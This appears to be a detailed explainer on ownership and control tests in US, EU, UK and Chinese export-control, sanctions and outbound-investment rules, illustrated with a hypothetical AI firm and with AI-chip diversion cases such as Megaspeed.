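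To assess indirect ownership, an investigator works down the chain one company at a time rather than multiplying the percentages. For each company, the investigator adds up the stakes of all owners who are listed or already covered. If the total is at least 50 percent, that company is covered too, and its whole stake in the next company counts. If the total is less, none of its stake counts.

In symbols, let *s* be each owner's share of a company, and let *c* be 1 for an owner that is listed or covered and 0 for any other. The company is covered if the sum of *s* × *c* over all its owners is at least 0.5. The listed firm's economic share, meaning its part of any profit, is a different sum, in which the percentages do multiply. The two can point in opposite directions:

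| Who owns what | Listed firm's economic share of B | Is B covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed firm owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| Listed firm owns 49% of A; A owns all of B | 49% | No |
| Listed firm owns 50% of A and 20% of B; A owns 30% of B | 35% | Yes |
| Listed firm owns 49% of A and 10% of B; A owns 90% of B | 54.1% | No |

The firm in the bottom row would receive most of B's profit, yet the restriction does not apply to B. A's 90 percent stake in B is not counted because the firm owns slightly less than 50 percent of A, so only the firm's direct 10 percent counts. The method makes more sense as a rough measure of influence than of wealth, because whoever runs A casts all of A's votes in B, including those that belong economically to A's other shareholders. But the 50 percent line is arbitrary. A shareholder with 49 percent often runs a company whose other shares are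 spread among many owners, while two equal partners may block each other.

A share register or a complete list of shareholders proves the ownership percentages if it names the real owners. A company may need only a tiny change to get below the threshold. If a listed firm owns 50 of 100 shares and the company issues one more share to somebody else, the firm's stake falls to 50 of 101, or 49.5 percent. The rule then no longer covers the company, even though its managers and technology are the same and the listed firm has sold nothing.

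### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

BIS adopted nearly the same ownership test on 29 September 2025 in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule. Any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by parties on the Entity List would automatically face the same restrictions as its owners. The rule applied the same threshold to companies owned by parties on the separate list of military end users, and by certain blocked persons on OFAC's list. BIS wanted to stop listed companies from evading the controls by forming new companies.

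In one of its worked examples, two listed companies, A and B, own 35 and 15 percent of an unlisted company, C. Their stakes add up to 50 percent, so C is covered. C owns half of a fourth company, D, which is also covered, although A and B have a combined economic share in it of only 25 percent. If A faces stricter licence terms than B, the stricter terms apply to C and D, even if A owns the 15 percent and B the 35.

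Cleary Gottlieb (2025) noted that BIS went further than OFAC by adding together stakes held by parties on different lists. OFAC generally combines only stakes held by parties under the same type of sanctions. In the law firm's example, a party on the military list owns 45 percent of a company and an Entity List party owns 10 percent. Their combined stake crosses the 50 percent threshold, and the company becomes subject to the Entity List party's restrictions if those are the broadest. Once a company is over the threshold, even a negligible stake held by certain Huawei companies could bring some foreign-made goods under US licensing requirements.

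The rule made exporters responsible for finding out who owned their customers. They would be liable for an unlicensed shipment even if they did not know who the owners were, and the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company. An exporter who knew that a listed party owned part of a customer, but couldn't establish how much, had to determine the share, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence. BIS also described a listed party's significant minority stake in a customer, or directors shared with a listed party, as a warning sign that called for more checks. It could still list a company in which listed parties owned less than 50 percent, and it invited comments on whether to lower that threshold. Companies restricted because of their owners could ask BIS to exclude them.

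The Affiliates Rule was in effect for only six weeks. On 1 November 2025, after trade talks with China, the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year. The suspension was to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). On that last day, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect and moved the end date to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in the notice for the extension or its length, but said it would consider the public comments on the rule in later rulemaking.

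For now, the older "legally distinct" standard applies to the Entity List. A separately registered company half-owned by an Entity List party can buy controlled goods on the same terms as an unrelated buyer, unless BIS has listed it by name or another restriction applies. OFAC's rule remains in force, so American firms still can't deal with a company half-owned by a blocked person. An exporter who signs a contract in December for delivery in February needs to know whether the customer would be covered if the suspension ended on schedule.

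### Control without a majority

A control test depends on who can direct a company's affairs. The United Kingdom's 2019 regulations on Russia sanctions combine it with a share count. They cover a company if a sanctioned person holds more than half its shares or votes, or has the right to appoint most of its board. They also cover it if one could reasonably expect the sanctioned person to be able to have its affairs run as they wish, by whatever means. A stake of exactly 50 percent meets OFAC's ownership threshold but not the British one. However, the British control test could easily cover a company whose sanctioned 49 percent shareholder chooses its managers, though OFAC's share count would not.

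Evidence of control is mostly in private documents that set out shareholder agreements, vetoes over the budget, and loans that the lender can call in at any time. A single large customer can also have great influence without owning shares. Reducing a stake to 49 percent therefore isn't enough to avoid a finding of control. A company is more likely to avoid one because nobody obtains the agreement that would prove control, or because the agreement is unwritten.

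The drawback of a control test is that it can be very wide. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the English Court of Appeal remarked that, read literally, the regulations might mean President Putin controls every company in Russia. A High Court judge soon read the test more narrowly, looking for influence that a sanctioned person actually had rather than influence they could acquire. An exporter can add up shareholdings to see whether they reach 50 percent, but may need a lawyer and several months to judge whether a shareholder could have a company run as they wish.

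China's security-review measures, the basis of the order against Manus, also count material influence as control. Under the American chip rules, the need for a licence depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, but BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to check whether people in China or the other embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers. Finding Chinese control doesn't by itself trigger the licence requirement, but it makes it harder for an exporter to claim ignorance if the customer's headquarters later turns out to be in China.

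### Share of business, and the rules for American investors

Investors who buy shares in an offshore structure like Tern's may be buying a company with no business of its own. Treasury's investment regulations therefore look at the offshore company's financial ties to China. They cover a company outside China that has a stake in, a board seat at or contractual power over a Chinese company doing covered work, if such Chinese companies account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. Any one of the four measures is enough. The regulations will almost always cover a Cayman company whose only asset is a laboratory in Hangzhou.

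American investors must notify Treasury of some deals in semiconductors and AI, and are barred from others in those fields and in quantum technology. Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the programme's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposal to revise the programme.

The October 2026 proposal would implement the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which Congress passed in December 2025. Before the act, the programme rested on an executive order that a later president could have withdrawn. The proposed rules would still bind "United States persons" and still divide foreign companies' work into technologies where investment requires notice and technologies where it is banned. Treasury plans to keep certain definitions from the existing regulations where the act permits. The tests of registration,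 headquarters, ownership and share of business are therefore a reasonable starting point for investors, though the final rules may differ. Comments close on 7 December.

The old regulations would continue to apply to investments made while they were in force. For a relocated company, an investigator has to apply the test in force on the day of the investment to the group as it stood that day. An American fund that bought shares in Tern Holdings in 2025 can't rely on a more lenient definition adopted in 2027, and a stricter one wouldn't apply to that purchase.

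Audited accounts, broken down by subsidiary, are the natural evidence for this test. A company can defeat the test by hiring elsewhere, or by closing or selling the Chinese office. It can also try to do so on paper by changing what one subsidiary charges another. If the Singapore company pays the Hangzhou subsidiary less for its engineers' code, Hangzhou's revenue shrinks, but Hangzhou still bears the cost of their salaries. Measuring spending as well as revenue makes such adjustments less useful.

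### A laboratory's own terms

Private suppliers can also apply nationality tests. In 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped selling to majority-Chinese-owned companies. A company that loses access this way has a dispute with its supplier rather than a government, and an export licence would not oblige the supplier to serve it.

A majority literally means more than half, so a company with exactly 50 percent Chinese ownership would pass Anthropic's test but fail OFAC's if its Chinese owners were blocked persons. Manus may now fail Anthropic's test, because Chinese capital reportedly dominates its ownership after the buy-back. If "dominates" means more than half, the group has lost the status that its move was partly meant to secure.

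### Tern under every test

In this exercise, Tern's two founders are Chinese citizens who now live in Singapore. They own 35 percent of Tern Holdings and may appoint four of its seven directors. The board meets in Singapore. The staff, who own 10 percent, are also Chinese citizens. The group spends $30 million a year, $18 million of it through the Hangzhou company. No owner is on an American or British restricted list. The group's models are powerful enough for Treasury's investment rules to apply.

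| Test | Where it is used | Tern's facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | GSA's clause and Treasury's investment regulations, each with other tests | Top company in the Cayman Islands, main office in Singapore, one subsidiary in China | Foreign to GSA; only the Hangzhou subsidiary is Chinese |
| Headquarters | BIS chip rules | Managers work in Singapore | Singaporean, if the managers really run the group from there |
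| Ultimate parent | BIS chip rules | Tern Holdings, whose directors meet in Singapore | Probably outside China, but the term has no clear definition |
| Majority ownership | OFAC's 50 percent rule; the suspended Affiliates Rule | Chinese citizens own 45 percent; no owner is listed | Not covered |
| Control without a majority | British sanctions on Russia; China's security review, for foreign investors | Two founders appoint four of seven directors | The founders control it, but neither is sanctioned |
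| Share of business | Treasury's investment regulations | 60 percent of spending is in Hangzhou | Chinese |
| Laboratory's terms | Anthropic | American funds own 55 percent | Allowed, if the funds' own investors don't change the count |

Chip sellers can treat Tern as a Singaporean company, although since November they have needed a licence to ship the chips to Singapore anyway. Its American investors must treat it as Chinese. Under China's technology-export law, the code that the Hangzhou engineers wrote is Chinese wherever its owner is registered.

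Only the share-of-business result depends on a figure that Tern could change within a year without changing its ownership. If Tern moved some engineering jobs from Hangzhou to Singapore, so that $14 million of the $30 million went through the Chinese company, that company's share of spending would fall to 47 percent. The funds' lawyers would still have to check revenue, net income, capital spending and the board. Under the current regulations, the whole company can count as Chinese if Chinese citizens hold at least half of the board's voting power.

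## Finding out who owns and controls a company

A test such as the 50 percent rule is only as reliable as the list of owners it is applied to. Tern can give an exporter a list within an hour, but the exporter needs some way to check it. Beneficial-ownership law, which grew out of campaigns against money laundering and corruption, can help. It requires companies, and often the banks and agents who serve them, to record the people who ultimately own or control each company.

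### Following the chain upward

An investigator starts with the company that signs the contracts, here Tern Pte, and buys its entry from the Singapore register. The entry lists the directors and one shareholder, Tern Holdings. Tern Holdings is a Cayman company, and the public can't look up its shareholders in the same way, so the investigator asks Tern for a certified copy of the Cayman company's shareholder list and asks the local agent who maintains the list to confirm it. If a shareholder is another company, the investigator does the same for that company. Every document needs a date, because a chart that combines a 2024 register entry with a 2026 shareholder list may show an ownership structure that never existed.

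The chain of ownership ends at people, a government, or a fund with many investors. Usually one group of people invests in a fund and another decides how to vote its shares. Under the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, a fund's beneficial owners include anyone who holds at least 25 percent of its units and anyone able to influence its investment policy. An exporter worried about Chinese money in Tern's American funds would ask who invested in them and who controls them.

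The regulation also requires companies to look for control even if they have already found an owner. Someone may control a company through a right to appoint most of its board, a veto, or power over how it distributes profits. Control can also come from informal agreements, family ties or nominees, who hold shares or directorships on someone else's instructions. The investigator therefore has to ask for the articles of association, private agreements and powers of attorney as well as the share list.

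The last step is to compare Tern's answers with records Tern didn't write, such as court files or filings in other countries. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) gives an example from 2018, when the organisation's Czech branch used Slovakia's publicly searchable register to discover that the Czech prime minister had been the sole beneficiary of a major agriculture company.

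If a company cannot identify any beneficial owner, the regulation requires it to file a statement explaining why, along with the details of its senior managers. These managers are listed because the company's search failed, and an investigator shouldn't mistake them for owners.

### Where a 25 percent line fails

Many regimes count a person as an owner at a stake of about 25 percent, but the exact threshold varies. The EU regulation covers anyone with 25 percent or more, while British companies report people with *more* than 25 percent. Four equal partners would therefore all count as owners under the EU rule, but none would under the British rule unless they had control in some other way.

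The 50 percent rule works down a chain one company at a time, while the EU method multiplies the percentages along each chain and adds up the results. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* gives the example of a person who holds 15 percent stakes through separate chains. Two such stakes total 30 percent, which exceeds the threshold. Multiplication alone would miss some people who clearly have power, so the regulation adds a provision for chains that combine ownership at one level with control at another. Control through shares means holding 50 percent plus one share. The table applies these rules to an invented shareholder, Ana.

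| Who owns what | Ana's multiplied share | Is Ana a beneficial owner through shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and four others own 20% each of the company | 20% | No |
| Ana owns 30% of each of two firms, and each firm owns half of the company | 30% | Yes |
| Ana owns 60% of a firm that owns 30% of the company | 18% | Yes, because Ana controls the firm |
| Ana owns 30% of a firm that owns 60% of the company | 18% | Yes, because the firm controls the company |
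| Ana owns 45% of a firm that owns 45% of the company | 20.25% | No |

In the top row, nobody reaches 25 percent. But if Ana lent the other four the money for their shares and they vote as Ana tells them, Ana directs every vote while owning only a fifth of the shares. The control test covers this arrangement, but an investigator can apply it only after finding the loan agreement or persuading one of the four to talk. In the bottom row, Ana may run both companies if many small investors own the remaining shares.

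Tern has the same problem. If the two founders split their 35 percent equally, each owns 17.5 percent, below the threshold. They count as controllers because they can appoint four of the seven directors. If that right were in a private letter instead of the articles of association, Tern Holdings could appear to have no controller.

The European Commission may lower the ownership threshold for high-risk types of company, normally to 15 percent or less, after an assessment due by July 2029. A 15 percent threshold would cover Tern's founders and the five equal holders, but not seven equal holders with 14.3 percent each.

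### Control by contract

Some Chinese technology groups control companies without owning any part of them. China limits foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet business, but many founders want foreign investors. To take foreign investment despite these limits, groups such as Alibaba and Baidu used variable interest entities, which are companies they control through contracts.

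Suppose Tern wants to run a public chatbot in China and needs a licence closed to foreign-owned companies. The founders form a new Chinese company, Tern Net, and own all its shares in their own names, so Tern Net can hold the licence. Tern Technology, which is foreign-owned through Singapore, signs contracts with Tern Net and the founders. Tern Net agrees to pay nearly all its profit to Tern Technology as service fees. The founders pledge their shares as security and give Tern Technology an option to buy them if the law allows it. They sign powers of attorney that let Tern Technology vote the shares. Accountants then include Tern Net in the group's accounts as if it were a subsidiary.

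Tern Holdings owns 0 percent of Tern Net, so a test that only counts shares misses the connection. The investigator can still find it in the group's audited accounts, which should name the companies they include, or in a pledge on the Chinese company register. Another clue is a founder who personally owns a company outside the ownership chain. Xiao held shares in Manus's Beijing company, which fits that part of the pattern but doesn't prove that contracts like Tern's existed.

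These contracts are weaker than ownership. The founders still hold the shares, and if they refused to cooperate, Tern Technology would have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce an arrangement designed to get round a Chinese restriction. In 2011, foreign investors learned how little protection they had when Yahoo, then a large shareholder in Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, now belonged to a Chinese company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

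### The Legal Entity Identifier

Companies in an ownership chain often have nearly identical names, sometimes in two scripts, so they are easy to confuse. The Legal Entity Identifier is a 20-character code unique to one legal entity. Governments promoted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which companies in a failing group owed money to whom. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation publishes the records for free. The last two characters of the code catch typing errors. If you replace each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divide the resulting number by 97, the remainder should be 1.

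Each record gives a company's legal name, registration number and address. Companies are also supposed to report their direct and ultimate parents, defined as the companies that consolidate them in their accounts. Tern Net would therefore name Tern Holdings as its ultimate parent, although the group owns none of its shares. If BIS adopted the same definition in its chip rules, exporters would be less unsure which company counts as a customer's ultimate parent.

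A company keeps its code when it changes its name or address, so investigators can use the code to follow a business through a move. The code identifies the company but not the people behind it. Many private companies have no code because they never trade in markets that require one. A company can also give a reason for not naming its parent, and an investigator should ask about that reason.

### The international standard

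The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the worldwide rules against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that their authorities can find out who really owns a company. Countries could once rely on a single source, such as the companies themselves or their banks, according to *Revision to Recommendation 24, Part II* (2024) by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart. In March 2022, FATF tightened the standard to require a combination of sources, which lets officials notice if a company gives its bank one owner and the register another. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance on beneficial ownership of legal persons* (2023) describes the guidance that followed a year later.

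FATF's members check one another through mutual evaluations, in which assessors from other countries review a country's laws and practice. *Behind the curtain* (Riccardi and Carenzo, 2023) explains that assessors grade technical compliance with Recommendation 24, and with Recommendation 25 on trusts, to measure whether the right laws exist, and separately grade Immediate Outcome 5 to measure whether those laws work. An exporter deciding how far to trust a country's ownership records should look at the grade for Immediate Outcome 5.

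FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* reports that countries combining several sources of ownership information did better at preventing misuse of companies. This is plausible, although better-funded governments may both use more sources and catch more criminals.

### What each government collects

The table compares five regimes in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who reports | Who may look |
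|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies formed in a member state | Authorities, banks and others with legal duties to check customers, and people with a "legitimate interest" |
| United Kingdom | Companies formed there | Anyone |
| United States | Foreign companies registered to do business in a state, about their foreign owners only | Mainly government agencies |
| Singapore | Companies formed there | Authorities; the public sees only directors and legal shareholders |
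| Cayman Islands | Companies formed there | Authorities, and some applicants with a legitimate interest |

The United States has moved furthest from the standard it helped write. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) began collecting ownership reports in 2024. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, puts the original number of reporting companies at about 32 million. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving about 20,000 foreign ones. In August 2026, the Treasury announced a final rule in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* and said FinCEN would delete what Americans had already filed.

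Tern could form a Delaware subsidiary to sell its software without anyone having to tell FinCEN that two people in Singapore controlled it. If Tern Pte itself registered to do business in Delaware, it would probably have to report them. Banks must still collect some ownership information when a company opens an account, so an American official may have to start there.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to restore the broader rule and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Sidley could not say whether FinCEN had begun the deletion. Other states want less reporting. In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the act itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review*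 (2026).

Britain's register is the easiest to use, but it may omit an owner behind a trust. The UK Government (2026) told a parliamentary committee in a February letter that a company must report a trust's beneficiary only if that person has significant influence or control over the trust. A passive beneficiary may appear only in a separate tax register, which the public can apply to consult.

The EU is still rebuilding access to its registers. In September 2026 the Commission sent formal letters to 18 member states that had not confirmed they had fully adopted the new rules. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that by late November only Austria had brought new access rules into force since the letters. Eleven states had taken no visible step.

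From July 2027 a foreign company that wins a public contract in the EU must also report its beneficial owners to a member state's register before signing. If Tern won a contract with a French ministry, for example, it would have to record ownership information in Europe that the Cayman Islands might not let an exporter see.

### Privacy and the right to look

Until 2022, EU law required member states to open their registers of beneficial owners to everybody. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that requirement after a company and a company's beneficial owner brought separate cases in Luxembourg. *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20* (2022) summarises the reasoning. Publishing ownership data lets an unlimited number of strangers learn about a person's finances, and they can copy and share the data indefinitely. The judges accepted that openness helps to fight money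 laundering, but they found public access too intrusive compared with the earlier system, which had admitted only people who could show a legitimate interest.

Transparency International EU replies that a company is legally separate from its owners, and that owners who use public legal structures should accept some publicity. It also calls the plaintiff's fear of kidnapping overstated, because the registers don't show anyone's total wealth and owners can usually give a work address. It goes too far in adding that many people publicise their wealth anyway, since the plaintiff may not be one of them. Its claim that no evidence links disclosure to harm is also hard to assess, because kidnappers are unlikely to explain how they chose a victim.

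A stronger, practical objection to the ruling is that the judges compared open registers with a working legitimate-interest system, which many countries didn't have. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes a 2025 test of these systems in 14 countries. Ireland and Hungary refused the organisation access, Hungary after four months. Germany had not answered a request from March. No country supplied historical data, such as the date somebody became an owner, which investigators need to establish who owned a company before it moved.

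The new EU rules address most of these complaints. They require a decision within 12 working days and give approved users access to past records. They also presume that anyone who may do business with a company has a legitimate interest, which should cover a chip supplier or a model developer checking a new customer. Suppliers will probably face delays until more states follow Austria.

### Whether the rules work

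The best evidence on compliance comes from *Global Shell Games*, for which Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients. The emails asked for a shell company, meaning one with no real business of its own, and asked what identity documents the firm would need. Under the international rules, a firm should have demanded a certified copy of a passport or something similar. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

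Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. In the international sample, 18.9 percent of the ordinary emails led to a demand for certified documents. When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, the figure fell to 14.2 percent. Telling firms about the FATF rule did not make them more likely to follow it. Firms were warier of a profile suggesting terrorist finance, with 58 percent not answering, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary email.

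By the researchers' later count, a customer would have to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens on average to get an untraceable company, but only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. In a separate American sample, just 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified documents. For an exporter examining Tern, a Delaware subsidiary could well be harder to trace than the Cayman company.

The researchers collected offers but did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. A passport also identifies only the person who presents it, who may be a nominee. The World Bank report *Signatures for Sale*, which draws on a similar exercise, calls nominee arrangements a major but underappreciated weakness.

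The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails leading to an offer with no identity check rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but it is hard to argue from these results that the new laws improved compliance.

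The 2022 paper also compares countries' laws in 2010 with how their firms behaved in the first experiment. Firms tended to behave better in countries with stricter laws. The paper calls this relationship relatively strong, but its r² is 0.17, so differences in the laws account for only about a sixth of the variation between countries. US firms were the most important exception, behaving much worse than US laws would suggest.

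Public registers were the main new policy of that decade, and for years nobody checked what companies wrote in them. The 2022 paper mentions that the British register listed one owner as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another as Mr XXXXXX. In November 2025 Companies House, which runs the register, began requiring new directors and controlling owners to prove their identity. That should remove obviously false names, but a nominee with a genuine passport would still pass.

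An unverified register may still deter some owners who want to stay anonymous. Transparency International EU points out that in 2020, the year after Luxembourg opened its register, more companies closed there than were created, for the first time in the country's history. Some owners may have closed companies to avoid being named, although others may just have closed dormant ones to avoid the paperwork.

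## Evasion by front company and re-registration: the cases and what exposed them

A customer whose ownership papers are in order can still lie about who will use the goods. Prosecutors say several buyers of AI servers have done this since the United States first restricted advanced chips in October 2022. Courts have decided few of these cases, so the public record consists mostly of charges, press investigations and official suspicions, with a few guilty pleas.

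### Buying for somebody else

In February 2025 Singapore charged three people with making false statements to obtain servers containing advanced AI chips. The home affairs minister said soon afterwards that an anonymous tip had started the inquiry. *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026) reports that police allege the accused misled Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who the end user would be. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that preliminary investigations found Dell and Super Micro servers went to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia.

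In July 2026, 17 months after the first charges, the police also charged four companies. By then they had seized S$56 million in assets, and none of the accused had entered a plea. On 13 November they charged a fifth person and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. According to the police account in EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), the two companies obtained 917 servers from another Singapore firm, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. That is about one purchase a week, averaging 22 servers. Orders of that size attract less attention than a single order for 917, but an honest, growing business might buy in the same way. NJ Global Financial's name is also weak evidence, since it doesn't suggest a buyer of AI servers.

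The Singapore charges concern what the buyers told their suppliers, so prosecutors can prove their case without finding any servers in China. They need to prove what the buyers said and knew. A signed end-use statement is good evidence of both, so suppliers have a reason to insist on one even from customers they trust.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a network sending Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* summarises the alleged method as false paperwork and relabelled hardware. Prosecutors said that buyers named customers in the United States, Thailand and Taiwan as the recipients, and that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had already pleaded guilty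 in October, admitting that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the money had come from China. A supplier can look for this sign without a site visit by checking whether payments come from the country where the customer says it will use the goods.

By November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The departments also confirmed an investigation of Megaspeed, a much larger buyer that had a website, data centres and an official partnership with Nvidia.

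### Megaspeed's owners and its chips

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. It began in 2015 as a Singapore company called 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its parent was 7Road Holdings, a Chinese games company. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, lists the later owners. About five months after the first American chip controls, 7Road sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, whom Thairath calls Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who later became its chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed officially became an Nvidia cloud partner.

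The first sale removed the Chinese games company from the chain of ownership, and the second left a Singaporean at the end of it. Neither sale is improper in itself, and a games company might well sell a subsidiary it no longer needed. The timing raises questions, although Nvidia may simply have been waiting for the sale to finish.

Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data suggest that between then and November 2025 it imported most of at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips. That total is about 800 times the cash it held at the end of 2023. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell series, the newest at the time, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

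Megaspeed hasn't explained where the money came from, but large customers sometimes finance the data centres they plan to use. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, rented Nvidia chips from Megaspeed. Cheong and Liang (2026) traced a financing link between the two through companies in Singapore and Malaysia in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. American rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent such chips outside China, so financing from Alibaba would explain how Megaspeed bought so much with so little cash, but it wouldn't show that any chips entered China.

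### Allegations and answers

Bloomberg compared trade documents with company data and interviews in several countries, and found that the imported chips didn't match the data centres meant to house them. The mismatch is weaker evidence than a count of chips on site, because a company may store equipment or rent space that outsiders don't know about. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

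The more specific allegations come from an October 2025 *New York Times* report, which Senator Cotton's office (2025) summarised in a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate. It described near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, orders routed through a subsidiary of the sanctioned Chinese company Inspur, and a Malaysian data centre where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Employees said they rarely saw the executives, who were mostly in China, and the letter says the chief executive lived in Shanghai.

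That last allegation could matter more than the boxes. If Megaspeed was run from Shanghai, it may have been a Chinese company under the American headquarters test all along, and exporters would have needed a licence even for chips that never left Malaysia. Share registers cannot show where the company was run from, but travel records, board minutes and payment approvals probably could.

Nvidia told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. It said it had inspected the data centres several times and accounted for all the chips. Yet according to the joint statement, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, six months before Bloomberg's article appeared. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes Nvidia as calling this a voluntary block, imposed although the government had neither listed Megaspeed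 nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell a supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in November 2026 that it had cooperated with American inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

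### Three years to a listing

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, within about a year of the November 2023 sale and well before the press published its findings. Its routine monitoring for chip diversion had picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

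BIS announced on 23 November 2026 that it was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, three years after the sale to the shell company and 17 months after the inspection. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule, which covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They include Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which press reports identify as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says Apex never diverted controlled chips. Exporters now need a licence to sell the seven companies any item covered by the export regulations, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

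The rule's stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies were involved, or would become involved, in diverting chips. It does not state that any diversion took place. Prosecutors would need to prove much more than a risk, and by early December 2026 no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported.

Singapore questioned a former chief executive of Megaspeed but found no basis for prosecution. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the prime minister said on 24 November that investigators were still examining whether Megaspeed itself had broken Singapore law. Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry denied having cleared the company and was checking for illegal re-exports. The ministry described its earlier visits to data centres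 used by Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, as routine.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees in a prepared statement on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The senior Democrat on one of the committees said that by the end of the interview Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told a Senate committee two days later that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. He did not name Megaspeed as the route in either remark. The House committee's Republican majority also said Huang did not know or could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to it, though other people at Nvidia may have better records.

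### The BIS warning signs

BIS published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* on 13 May 2025, the same month the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for the Megaspeed records. The guidance lists 11 warning signs. The table compares each one with the public evidence on Megaspeed and indicates whether an honest new cloud company might show the same sign.

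| Warning sign | Megaspeed | Honest start-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Almost certainly; it belonged to a games company | Yes, always |
| Existing customer's orders rose sharply after October 2022 | Does not apply | Yes, in an AI boom |
| Residential address and no other site | No public sign | Rarely, for large orders |
| Little online presence, or versions of the website that differ by language | No public sign | Yes, at first |
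| Unknown installation site, or unclear headquarters or ultimate parent | Disputed; executives allegedly worked from China | Rarely |
| Recipient in an unrelated business, such as freight | No public sign | Sometimes |
| Address shared with, or similar to, that of a restricted party | No public sign when it was buying | Sometimes, in a shared building |
| End user has no distinct premises | Partly; allegedly near-empty offices | Yes |
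| Buyer in a country where the chips already need a licence | No, when it was buying | Yes |
| Data centre cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space | Disputed; reporters found a mismatch, Nvidia says it found the chips | Sometimes, during building |
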